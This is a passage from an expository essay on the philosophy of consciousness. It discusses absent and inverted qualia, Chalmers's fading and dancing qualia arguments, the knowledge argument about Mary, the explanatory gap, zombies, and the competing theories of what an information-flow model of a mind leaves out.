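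An opponent can respond by imagining two people who are functionally identical at every level but see different colours. Tye thinks this creates a problem for opponents who believe that experience is physical. They can just as easily imagine inverted colours in two people who are identical molecule for molecule, but as physicalists they have to say that this is impossible. They then need some further reason to trust their imagination about functional duplicates, and Tye has not found a convincing one. Philosophers who think qualia are non-physical avoid this objection, but they have to explain how qualia could affect what people do.

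### The nation of China

Some thought experiments remove experience instead of changing it. In 1978 Block imagined a billion people in China controlling an artificial body by two-way radio. Each person does the job of one neuron, following instructions displayed in the sky, and their signals duplicate the causal organisation of a brain. (A human brain has about a hundred times as many neurons, but the argument doesn't depend on the number.) When somebody treads on the body's foot, the nation goes through the same pattern of signals as a person in pain. If pain is a functional state, the nation itself is in pain, in addition to anything its citizens feel. Block thought there was at least a prima facie doubt that the system feels anything. Unlike a zombie, the nation differs physically from a person, so a physicalist can consistently deny that it feels pain.

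Skokowski (2022), in *Sensing Qualia*, thinks such cases show that functionalism leaves qualia out. He prefers John Searle's example of beer cans hanging from a string between two trees. If the string is jiggled for long enough, the argument goes, some of the cans' parts will take on the causal roles that someone's brain has when he sees a yellow daisy. But passing through a matching series of states isn't enough to have the same organisation. It must also be true that if one part had been in a different state, the others would have responded as the corresponding neurons would. A few cans on a string are very unlikely to meet this condition. Block's example is better because the citizens follow rules that cover every case.

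William Lycan accepts that the nation of China would have experiences, and thinks we doubt this because of our size. A creature as small as a neuron, inside a human head, might feel certain that nothing around it could be conscious. It would be wrong, and we may be making the same mistake about a system in which we would be the neurons. This is a reason to distrust the intuition that the nation feels nothing, but it isn't evidence that Lycan is right.

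Shoemaker argues that a full functional duplicate of a person must have some experiences. The duplicate would have all of her beliefs, including beliefs about its own states. If the nation of China duplicated a person in pain, it would therefore believe that it was in pain, and Shoemaker holds that nothing could have such beliefs without having some experiences. Illusionists would reject this last step, because they think a system can represent itself as having a painful feeling that doesn't exist. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the nation experiences something, not that its pain feels like ours. Shoemaker accepts this limit, since he thinks inverted qualia are possible even though absent qualia are not.

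### One neuron at a time

Chalmers (1995) tries to get past this clash of intuitions in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. The idea that a billion people with radios could produce an experience seems odd, but no odder than the fact that 10¹¹ neurons do. He grants that a functional duplicate without experience is logically possible, and asks whether the laws of nature in our world allow one.

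Chalmers describes a system's functional organisation by listing its parts, the states each part can be in, and how each state depends on earlier states and on inputs. Two systems count as duplicates if they are in corresponding states and share an organisation detailed enough to determine everything they are disposed to do. This condition is much stronger than carrying the same number of bits. It is also stronger than behaving alike, so the networks in the unfolding argument need not count as duplicates. Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance is that duplicates of a conscious system have exactly the same experiences.

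His argument against absent qualia begins with a man, whom we can call Dave, looking at bright red and yellow uniforms at a noisy basketball game.

1. Suppose that a silicon duplicate of Dave, called Robot, experiences nothing.
2. We could get from Dave to Robot by replacing his neurons one at a time with chips that respond to signals exactly as the neurons did. His functional organisation, and so everything he says and does, would stay the same throughout.
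3. Somewhere along the way, his experience would have to vanish suddenly or fade gradually.
4. If it vanished suddenly, replacing one neuron, or even a few molecules, would wipe out a whole field of vivid experience. No known law of nature has a jump like that in it.
5. If it faded, there would be someone halfway along, called Joe, who sees tepid pink and insists that he sees bright red. He would complain of a throbbing headache when he felt only a twinge. Joe would be conscious, rational and free of any malfunction, yet wrong about almost everything he was experiencing.
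6. Both outcomes are very implausible, so Robot probably has experiences after all.

Small causes can have large effects elsewhere in nature, as they do in the weather. Chalmers replies that these effects still pass through all the values in between, so experience would fade rather than vanish suddenly. He originally added that if experience could vanish suddenly, we could make it blink on and off by switching back and forth between one neuron and its replacement chip. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, finds this less absurd than it sounds. Some scientists suspect that ordinary consciousness comes in separate frames, with gaps we wouldn't notice because we wouldn't be conscious during them.

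The claim about Joe is more vulnerable. Mogensen reports Block's objection that Joe does malfunction, because his introspective processes get everything wrong. Chalmers says that Joe is working properly because he is functionally identical to Dave. But this assumes that working properly depends only on functional organisation, and someone who believes in absent qualia has no reason to grant that. She already thinks that Robot's reports of vivid colours are false, although Robot works just as Dave does. She could easily add that chips make Joe's reports unreliable too. Mogensen agrees that the argument needs more support here, but he still finds Joe's situation bizarre and would not be surprised if someone could repair the argument.

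Mogensen's own objection is that Dave's experience might neither fade nor suddenly vanish. Suppose seeing the game vividly just is a pattern of activity across the whole brain. The pattern stays the same as chips replace neurons, but it becomes less and less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity, because nobody can say exactly how many neurons a brain needs. Halfway along, it is indeterminate whether Joe has Dave's vivid experience, and it is definitely false that he has any other. So Joe does not see tepid pink while believing he sees bright red. No single replacement changes it from true to false that he has the vivid experience, either. On some theories of vagueness, truth comes in degrees. If 70% of the reasonable ways to draw the line counted Joe's mixture of cells and chips as a brain, it would be 70% true that he sees bright red, and the figure would fall gradually to zero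 as chips replaced more neurons.

This response relies on two assumptions, which Mogensen considers plausible but admits are controversial. One is that each experience depends on activity across the whole brain, which some neuroscientists dispute. The other is that consciousness can have borderline cases. Borderline cases of baldness are familiar, but it is hard to understand what it would be for there to be no fact about whether Joe's head hurts. Block's objection seems the more serious of the two because it needs neither assumption.

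Even if the argument worked, it would establish only what duplicates would experience if the laws of nature allow them to exist. Mogensen notes that silicon duplicates of a brain might be impossible, for instance if no chip could do everything a neuron does, and that organisational invariance would still be true in that case.

### A switch in the head

Chalmers has a separate argument against inverted qualia, which also takes the form of a gradual replacement.

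1. Suppose that a silicon duplicate of Dave sees blue where Dave sees red.
2. Replace his neurons in ten stages. Since red and blue look so different, at least one of the stages must make a noticeable difference to how the uniforms look.
3. Stop just before that stage. Build the next set of chips as a spare circuit beside the neurons it would replace, and add a switch that puts one or the other in control.
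4. Each time someone flips the switch, the uniforms change colour in Dave's experience, and he is conscious throughout. His functional organisation stays the same, however, so he notices nothing, even if he is staring at the uniforms and flipping the switch himself.
5. It is very implausible that someone could overlook such large changes while paying full attention, so the duplicate probably sees red as Dave does.

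This seems to be a better test than the slow change that Dennett imagined for the coffee taster Chase, because Dave doesn't have to compare today's colours with those of six years ago. But in the blog post *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge* (2010), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel explains why Dave might miss the change. Suppose the switch affects an area at the back of the brain, while introspection takes place at the front. The chips are designed to send forward exactly the same signals as the neurons, so introspection receives nothing that could reveal a difference. It therefore wouldn't be absurd for Dave to miss a real one.

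A reader of the post defended Chalmers by pointing out that he never claimed to have found a contradiction, only that such a radical separation between experience and judgement is unlikely in the actual world. That is a fair description of the argument, but Schwitzgebel's point still weakens it. We are confident that people notice large changes in colour because, in ordinary cases, a change in how something looks goes with a change in the signals that reach the rest of the brain. We have no experience of cases in which the signals stay the same. Chalmers first thought that the switch made this the stronger of his two arguments, but according to Mogensen, he now puts more weight on the case of Joe.

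Chalmers calls his conclusion nonreductive functionalism. If it is true, organisation determines experience by a law of nature, but an experience isn't the same thing as a functional state. Ben's crossed wires would then make no difference to how the lights look to him, if his organisation matches Ann's in enough detail. Someone who knew only that they match still wouldn't know how the lights look to either of them.

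### Ernie and Johnny

Rapaport thinks that inverted qualia are less mysterious if we compare qualia with numbers. He starts from three claims that can't all be true: that everything mental is functional, that qualia are mental, and that qualia are not functional. For a similar problem in mathematics he turns to Paul Benacerraf, who in 1965 described two boys, Ernie and Johnny, who have learned arithmetic from different definitions. Both start with the empty set, ∅, as 0. Ernie identifies each later number with the set of all the numbers before it, and Johnny identifies it with the set that contains only the previous number. Their versions of 3 are

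Ernie: 3 = {∅, {∅}, {∅, {∅}}}

Johnny: 3 = {{{∅}}}

Ernie defines 3 as a set with three members, including 1, while Johnny defines it as a set with one member, which isn't 1. They still agree about every sum, because both of their number series satisfy the axioms of arithmetic. Benacerraf concluded that neither set is really the number 3. Anything can serve as 3 if it belongs to a series with the right structure.

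Rapaport proposes that a quale has a role and a filler. The role is what the state does in an agent's mental life, such as responding to red traffic lights and leading to the word "red". The filler is whatever plays that role in a particular agent, such as a pattern of neurons firing. Only the role is functional. He compares the role to a variable in a program and the filler to its value. Two agents have inverted qualia if the same variable has different values in them, and an agent has absent qualia if the variable has no value. We can choose to call the fillers mental, but then we have to give up the claim that everything mental is functional.

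He also compares a quale to the starting value of a repeated calculation. If the rule is to keep adding 2, starting at 0 gives 0, 2, 4, 6, and starting at 1 gives 1, 3, 5, 7. The results differ at every step, so anyone who saw them could tell the two calculations apart. Ernie and Johnny are a better model of inverted spectra, because no one could tell from their sums which sets they are using.

Rapaport and Chalmers disagree about whether changing what fills a role would change experience. Rapaport allows that what fills the role of red in one agent might fill the role of green in another, and that red things would then look different to them. Chalmers's argument about the switch is directed against this possibility. The comparison with numbers doesn't help to decide between them, because changing the set that plays the role of 3 makes no difference to arithmetic, but that doesn't show whether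 changing the filler would make a difference to experience.

Rapaport is content not to know which set the number 3 really is, but he isn't content with the same ignorance about red. Once Ernie has learned arithmetic, he has no reason to think he is missing anything. But someone who looks at a red traffic light seems to be aware of a particular quality as well as a role. Rapaport admits that even if the right neurons are firing in his head, he still doesn't know why he experiences the light as red and not as the sound of a bell, or why he experiences it at all.

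## What would a complete account of the information leave unexplained?

Rapaport has seen red traffic lights all his life and still doesn't know why they look red to him. In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a scientist, Mary, who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has never seen red. She has always lived in a black-and-white room, where she learned these facts from black-and-white books and screens. We can suppose that one of the books contains a complete information-flow model of a person looking at a rose, with every variable from the cones in the eye to the muscles that pronounce "red", and every probability that links them. When Mary leaves the room and sees a red rose, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. But she already knew all the physical facts, so Jackson concluded that some facts are not physical.

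Philosophers call this the knowledge argument. Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, mentions an earlier version from 1925, in which C. D. Broad imagined a "mathematical archangel" who knows everything about the structure of atoms but can't deduce the smell of ammonia. Knut Nordby, a Norwegian scientist who studied the physiology of colour vision but had no cones himself, was a real counterpart to Mary.

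### Three meanings of "information"

Whether Mary gains information from the rose depends on what we mean by the word.

In Shannon's sense, information is an amount. If Mary thinks the first flower she sees is equally likely to be red or white, seeing that it is red gives her 1 bit about its colour. A note with the word "red" on it would have given her the same bit. If a guard had already told her the colour, seeing the flower would give her no bits about its colour. She would still seem to learn what red looks like, so what she learns can't be the bits about the flower's colour.

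People also use "information" for the facts that a science contains. In this sense, Mary has all the physical information before she leaves the room, so she can't gain any more.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, used a third meaning, in which gaining information means ruling out possibilities. For example, the report "warm" gives a listener information about the lamp because it rules out a blue light. Before Mary leaves the room, she has ruled out every physical possibility except the actual one. If she still gains information when she sees the rose, at least two possibilities must have remained, alike in every physical respect but different in what it is like to see red. If she thought two such possibilities equally likely, seeing the rose would give her 1 bit that no measurement of her eyes or brain could have supplied.

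In *What Experience Teaches*, David Lewis (1988) called this "phenomenal information". His own example was the taste of Vegemite, a yeast spread. He didn't find it credible that lessons in physiology could teach someone that taste. But he was a materialist, so he thought two possibilities couldn't differ in any way without differing physically, and he wrote that for a materialist, granting the existence of phenomenal information "would be defeat". His reply to the "hypothesis of phenomenal information" was to deny that knowing what an experience is like is a matter of having information.

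### Knowing how

According to Lewis, someone who knows what an experience is like is able to remember it, imagine it and recognise it when it comes again. She can also use her imagination to predict what she will do, such as whether she would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. Mary gains abilities like these when she sees the rose, and it is no surprise that she couldn't get them from a book.

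Lewis described a two-part device to show how a system could have all the information but lack the ability. One part is a data bank that stores the information people give it and answers questions. The other makes a template of any pattern it is shown and uses the template to recognise that pattern again. If the device had no way to turn a stored description into a template, it could hold a full description of a pattern and still fail to recognise it. Showing it the pattern would give it a template but no new information, only information it already had in a more usable form. On this view, Mary's ignorance comes from the way human brains happen to work. If a designer added a routine for turning descriptions into templates, the device could recognise patterns it had never been shown.

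One objection to the idea that Mary gains only abilities is that she can also think "*this* is what red looks like", which seems to be a fact. Schwarz argues in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not* that Lewis could accept this. Lewis allowed that Mary learns facts about her own situation, such as that she is seeing colours now, and that she may acquire new concepts. He denied only that she rules out any possible way for the world to be. According to Schwarz, a critic therefore has to show either that the abilities come with information that rules out such possibilities, or that having the abilities is not the same as knowing what the experience is like.

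In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Tye takes the second route. Suppose the rose is a particular shade, red-17. While Mary looks at it, she knows what it is like to see exactly that shade. But human memory for colour is so coarse that if someone later shows her red-17 and red-18, she can't reliably pick out the one that matches the rose. Nor can she imagine red-17 as distinct from its neighbours. So while she is having the experience, she knows what it is like without having the abilities that are supposed to make up that knowledge.

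*Knowing what it's like* (2023) argues that this kind of knowledge comes in degrees, so that even Lewis, who never tasted Vegemite, had some idea of the taste. If so, that helps Lewis somewhat, because the next day Mary's rough ability to recognise red could match her rough knowledge of it. But Tye's case is about what she knows while she is still looking at the rose, and that knowledge seems to be as exact as the shade. Lewis would have to find an ability that she has only then. For instance, she can point to the rose and say which other flowers match it. But it seems odd to say that her knowledge of how red-17 looks consists in being able to do this, because she can do it only by relying on how the flowers look.

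### Old facts, new concepts

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* identifies nine controversial assumptions in such arguments. Lewis rejects the assumption that Mary's new knowledge is informational. Other physicalists accept that it is, but say it concerns a fact she already knew.

Someone can know that Cicero was an orator without knowing that Tully was, although Cicero and Tully were the same man. Similarly, Mary may have known about a certain brain state under its scientific description. When she sees the rose, she enters that state and acquires a "phenomenal concept", which lets her think of the state as *this* experience. She makes a discovery, but it is about the same brain state she already knew about.

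Lewis doubted that new concepts were enough. People who learn Russian also get new ways of representing things, but nobody thinks there are facts that only Russian speakers can know. A defender of phenomenal concepts can reply that, unlike a Russian word, the concept Mary acquires has no translation in the language of her books.

That reply creates another difficulty for the view. Somebody who knew enough history could work out that Cicero was Tully. Mary could work out from physics alone that water is H2O, because she could deduce which substance fills the lakes, freezes in winter and puts out fires. But on this view, no amount of knowledge would let her deduce that a certain brain state is the experience of red. Chalmers points out that elsewhere in science, only basic laws of nature can't be derived from anything deeper, and a basic law connects two different things. These physicalists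 have a principle with the same status as a basic law but call it an identity, and he thinks they do so mainly to save physicalism.

Some physicalists answer that phenomenal concepts are unusual, and that this explains why we can't derive the identity between an experience and a brain state. Brian Loar proposed that they work like the concepts we use to recognise something as "one of those". A walker may recognise a kind of cactus without knowing its scientific name, and later learn its species. But she recognises the cactus by its look, which is distinct from its species, so we can see how she could have two concepts of one plant that seem unconnected. People recognise pain by how it feels rather than by some further sign, and how it feels is what the physicalist was trying to identify with a brain state. Tye had proposed a theory of phenomenal concepts himself, but by 2009 he thought physicalists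 were mistaken to rely on them.

Jackson later rejected his own argument and became a physicalist. His change of mind doesn't refute the argument, since a physicalist still has to explain why Mary seems to learn a fact about colour experience.

### The explanatory gap

In 1983 Joseph Levine described the difficulty as a problem of explanation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives his contrast between heat and pain. Once scientists found that heat is the motion of molecules, they could explain everything heat does, such as why it melts ice and makes mercury expand. If they also found that pain is the firing of certain nerve fibres, called C-fibres, they could explain why a person in pain pulls her hand away and calls for help. But nothing about the firing would explain why it hurts, or why it doesn't feel like an itch instead.

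A gap in our understanding need not be a gap in the world. Thomas Nagel thought that experience might be physical in a way we don't yet have the concepts to understand, much as an ancient Greek could not have understood how matter could be energy. Colin McGinn suggests that human minds may never be able to form the concepts they would need. The zombie argument, which concerns exact physical duplicates of people that have no experiences, is an attempt to get from the gap in our understanding to a conclusion about the world. Chalmers states the argument as follows:

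1. It is conceivable that there are zombies.
2. If zombies are conceivable, they are metaphysically possible.
3. If they are metaphysically possible, consciousness is not physical.
4. So consciousness is not physical.

Zombies are "metaphysically possible" if they could have existed in a sufficiently different world, perhaps one with other laws of nature. Chalmers doesn't think they could exist in our world, so the argument is consistent with his view that Dave's experience would stay the same if chips replaced his neurons. Saul Kripke's picture of creation helps with premise 3. If God could have made all the physical things in our world without making any experience, he had to do something more to make experience.

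Functionalists and illusionists reject premise 1. Daniel Dennett suggests that people who think they are imagining a zombie are only imagining something very like a person. Eric Marcus argues that to imagine a creature without experience, we would have to imagine being it, and there would be nothing to imagine. Marcus's objection seems weak, because we can conceive of a stone that lacks experience without imagining being one.

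Physicalists who rely on phenomenal concepts usually accept that zombies are conceivable (premise 1) but deny that this makes them possible (premise 2). We can conceive that water is not H2O, but if Kripke is right, nothing else could have been water. Michael Tye can conceive that he is not Tye but an impostor with false beliefs about his past. If he is in fact Tye, this is impossible. So some conceivable things are impossible, and zombies may be among them.

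Chalmers replies that in these cases people conceive of something possible but describe it wrongly. There could have been a planet whose lakes held a different clear liquid. If Kripke is right, that liquid would not be water, even if it looked and behaved like water. We can't redescribe the zombie in this way, because anything that feels like pain is pain. We could only be misdescribing the physical side of the zombie world, which might have the same physical structure as ours but different stuff filling that structure. Chalmers accepts this as a loophole, but a physicalist who used it would have to say that consciousness depends on what physical things are like in themselves, which most physicalists don't want to say.

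### Structure and dynamics

Both arguments rely on our judgements about imaginary people. Chalmers also argues from the form that physical theories take, which bears more directly on information-flow models:

1. A physical description of the world consists of structure and dynamics.
2. From truths about structure and dynamics, we can deduce only further truths about structure and dynamics.
3. Truths about consciousness are not truths about structure and dynamics.
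4. So we can't deduce truths about consciousness from a physical description.

"Structure" here includes the arrangement of things in space and time, and more abstract arrangements, such as the range of values an electric charge can take. "Dynamics" covers how these things change and affect one another. Chalmers argues against expecting a future physics to contain more than this, because relativity and quantum mechanics, though revolutionary, added only new structures and new rules for how they change.

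He supports premise 2 with examples from the rest of science. Chemistry follows from physics, and biology from chemistry, in ways nobody would have guessed. But growth, self-repair and reproduction are complicated patterns of structure and change, so it makes sense that simpler patterns could combine to form them.

An information-flow model fits premise 1 exactly. The joint distribution for the agent with the three lights is a table of probabilities, and the rules for its memory and actions determine how one set of values leads to the next. We can deduce less obvious facts from the table, such as that anyone who hears only "warm" or "cool" must misidentify at least 13% of the lights, but that figure is also just a probability.

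If we can't deduce an experience from an information-flow model, this may only be because the model omits some physical facts. The table doesn't imply that the agent's wires are copper, for example, and nobody concludes that copper is non-physical. To show that experience is not physical, Chalmers has to argue that we can't deduce it from all the physical facts, and that if we can't, it isn't physical. Physicalists who rely on phenomenal concepts can accept the first claim without accepting the second.

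A theorist could try to avoid the argument by proposing that structure and dynamics explain what a state represents, or what information it carries, and that this in turn explains the experience. Chalmers objects that words like "representation" and "information" have two senses here. In one sense, an agent represents red if it responds to red in suitable ways. A model can explain that, but it doesn't explain experience. In the other sense, an agent represents red if it has an experience as of something red. Explaining this would explain experience, but we can't derive that explanation from the model. Dretske's theory works only if "information" has the same sense at both steps. He could reply that there is only one sense, and that experience consists in representing things in a certain way. But then he is denying premise 3, and needs a reason to do so.

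There is also a technical objection. Roelofs, in *The Compatibility of the Structure-and-Dynamics Argument and Phenomenal Functionalism about Space*, reports that Chalmers counts truths about space as structural but elsewhere defines spatial terms by their role in causing spatial experiences. Daniel Stoljar and Melissa Ebbers point out that these definitions make it trivial to derive truths about experience from truths about structure. If "square" partly means whatever causes experiences of squareness, a description of a square already mentions experience. Roelofs argues that a small change to the premise avoids the problem. The problem doesn't arise for an information-flow model, because we can write down the variables and their probabilities without spatial terms.

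### Are qualia structures?

The premise that consciousness is more than structure and dynamics is the most disputed one. Loorits (2014), in *Structural qualia*, begins with three claims that each seem plausible but are hard to hold together:

- We can fully analyse everything that natural science studies in terms of structure.
- Consciousness is, or has, something more than structure.
- Natural science can explain consciousness.

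Chalmers accepts the first two and rejects the third. Kristjan Loorits rejects the second, arguing that even a quale such as the look of red, which seems to have no parts, is a structure whose parts we fail to notice.

Loorits takes the details from Francis Crick and Christof Koch. They hypothesize that each aspect of an experience has its own small group of neurons, probably between 100 and 1,000, called an essential node. A person becomes conscious of red when activity in the node for red passes a certain threshold. That node connects to many others, which stand for things that she or her ancestors have associated with red. Their activity also rises but stays below the threshold. Each of these nodes affects the brain's planning areas too little for her to notice or report it, but their combined effect is large. For example, if the planning areas respond only to an input of at least 1, and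 200 connected nodes contribute 0.01 each, no single node would register, but their total of 2 would. She would then be aware of something very specific but unable to say what it was made of. Loorits identifies the redness of red with this network of unconscious associations.

Loorits thinks we can sometimes glimpse the structure of a quale. In Dennett's guitar example, a listener who has heard a note's overtones separately can then hear them in the note, which had seemed simple before. Loorits predicts that a future device could do the same for colour by stimulating the nodes associated with red one at a time, until the person recognised them as parts of the red she had been seeing. If scientists used such a device and found a quale it could not break down, his theory would be wrong.

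This is an unusually clear prediction for a theory of qualia. But the overtones are also sounds with their own qualities, so in the guitar example we explain one quality by several others. Loorits answers that the parts have no qualities until they become conscious, when each activates its own network of associations. That avoids an inconsistency, but it means the listener never observes parts without qualities forming a whole that has one. Loorits accepts that nobody could experience the full structure of a quale directly, so we could never be as sure that the quale is that structure as we are of what wood is made of.

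Olo is a problem for this account. It is the intense blue-green that people saw when a laser stimulated only their M cones. Neither they nor their ancestors had encountered that signal before, so past encounters with it couldn't have supplied the associations. Loorits could say that the signal activated the existing associations of blue and green unusually strongly. But it seems at least as likely that the colour depended on how the visual system combines signals from the cones, regardless of what the participants associated with the result.

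Even if Loorits is right that red has hidden parts, Chalmers can repeat his argument, because premise 3 doesn't require qualia to be simple. Chalmers accepts that experiences have a structure, such as the pattern of similarities among colours, but says that it is a structure of felt qualities and so differs in kind from anything in physics. Mary could read a complete map of the associations for red and, it seems, still not know what red looks like. Loorits's theory gives a good reason to doubt that an experience is simple just because it seems simple, but to explain what Mary learns when she sees red, he would have to add something like Lewis's abilities or a phenomenal concept.

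In 2014 Loorits called his proposal "nothing less than a solution to the hard problem". In *Phenomenal Consciousness as a Structure in Our Brains* (2019), he still opposes Chalmers directly, but writes more cautiously of narrowing the explanatory gap, "if not closing" it. *The hidden structure of consciousness* reviews three decades of attempts to find the structure of experience in neurons, electromagnetic fields or quantum physics, and concludes that none seems to have bridged the gap.

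### What is missing from the model?

Even if philosophers agreed on a model that included every detail of an agent's structure and dynamics, they could still disagree about what it leaves out.

| View | What the model omits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | Nothing | There seems to be something more to explain |
| Illusionism | Nothing real | Pain doesn't have the feel it seems to have |
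| Physicalism with phenomenal concepts | A way of knowing facts that the model already covers | Nobody can derive the identity of brain states and experiences |
| Russellian monism | The intrinsic nature of whatever carries the structure | Nobody knows how small natures combine into one experience |
| Dualism | Further facts about experience | Experience either interferes with physics or has no physical effects |

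A functionalist needn't deny that pain hurts. Lewis held that having pain and feeling pain are the same thing, so a theory of what pain is must also be a theory of how it feels. He compared asking whether a state is pain while ignoring how it feels to asking whether a number is composite while ignoring its factors. Functionalists often compare experience with life, which some biologists once wrongly thought required a special vital force. Chalmers answers that these biologists doubted whether a mechanism could grow or reproduce, and were proved wrong when others found the mechanisms. Their mistake doesn't show that people who ask about experience are also mistaken, because those people claim that experience is something beyond the functions associated with it, and the biologists made no such claim about life.

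Chalmers's speculation that the intrinsic nature of physical things may be experience is a form of Russellian monism, named after Bertrand Russell. Physics describes mass, for example, as whatever makes an object resist acceleration, but doesn't specify what that is. Russellian monists propose that the missing intrinsic properties are either experiences or "protophenomenal", meaning that they are not experiences themselves but form experiences when combined in the right way. Experience would then have a place in the physical world without any change to the equations of physics. On this view, Mary's books would have described what physical things do but not their intrinsic nature.

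The combination problem arises again, because the properties of many particles have to make up one person's experience. Ann's and Ben's crossed wires contain the same kinds of particles, and so does a brain whether the person is seeing red or blue. Any difference in experience would therefore have to come from how the particles are arranged, and arrangement is structure. The Russellian needs rules for which arrangement of intrinsic properties makes which experience, and Chalmers concedes that nobody has any. Some monists try to avoid the problem by attributing intrinsic experiences to whole patterns of neurons. But if the particles already account for everything the neurons do, experiences that belong only to the larger pattern have no effects.

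Dualists have to explain how non-physical experience could affect behavior. Many philosophers and scientists believe that the physical world is causally closed, meaning that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. If so, when a woman burns her hand and pulls it away, activity in her nerves and muscles is enough to explain the movement. If her pain is a further, non-physical fact, it seems to play no part in causing the movement.

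Interactionists say that physical causes don't fully explain physical events, because experiences affect them too. Chalmers thinks quantum mechanics leaves room for this. On the standard account, a particle can be in a mixture of two positions until a measurement puts it in one of them. The theory doesn't specify what counts as a measurement, but if measurement requires a conscious observer, experience has a physical effect. Other versions of quantum mechanics give observers no role. Quantum theory also fixes the probability of each outcome, so experiences probably couldn't steer events towards what a person wanted without changing those probabilities. Chalmers acknowledges that there is little direct evidence that physical causes can't fully explain behaviour.

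Epiphenomenalists accept that the physical world is closed and conclude that experiences have no physical effects. We can model this view as information flow by adding a variable Q for experience to the agent with the lights. If each internal state, r, o or b, produces a different experience and nothing depends on Q, then the experience and the report "warm" or "cool" share 0.81 bits, because both depend on the internal state. But changing Q directly would not change the report, so the flow from experience to report is zero on Ay and Polani's measure.

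On this view, the woman's pain doesn't make her say "it hurts", and the taste of the coffee has no effect on anything Chase says about it. Chalmers replies that we only observe experiences followed by actions, which we would also observe if the brain caused both. He also argues that the woman can still know she is in pain, because the pain is part of her belief that she is in pain and doesn't have to cause it. This may explain how she knows, but it doesn't explain why her words are right. The laws that link brains to experiences could have been different, so that the same brain made her say "it hurts" while she felt a pleasant warmth. Chalmers admits that an epiphenomenalist has to either find a reason to expect what people say to match what they feel, or treat the match as something like luck.
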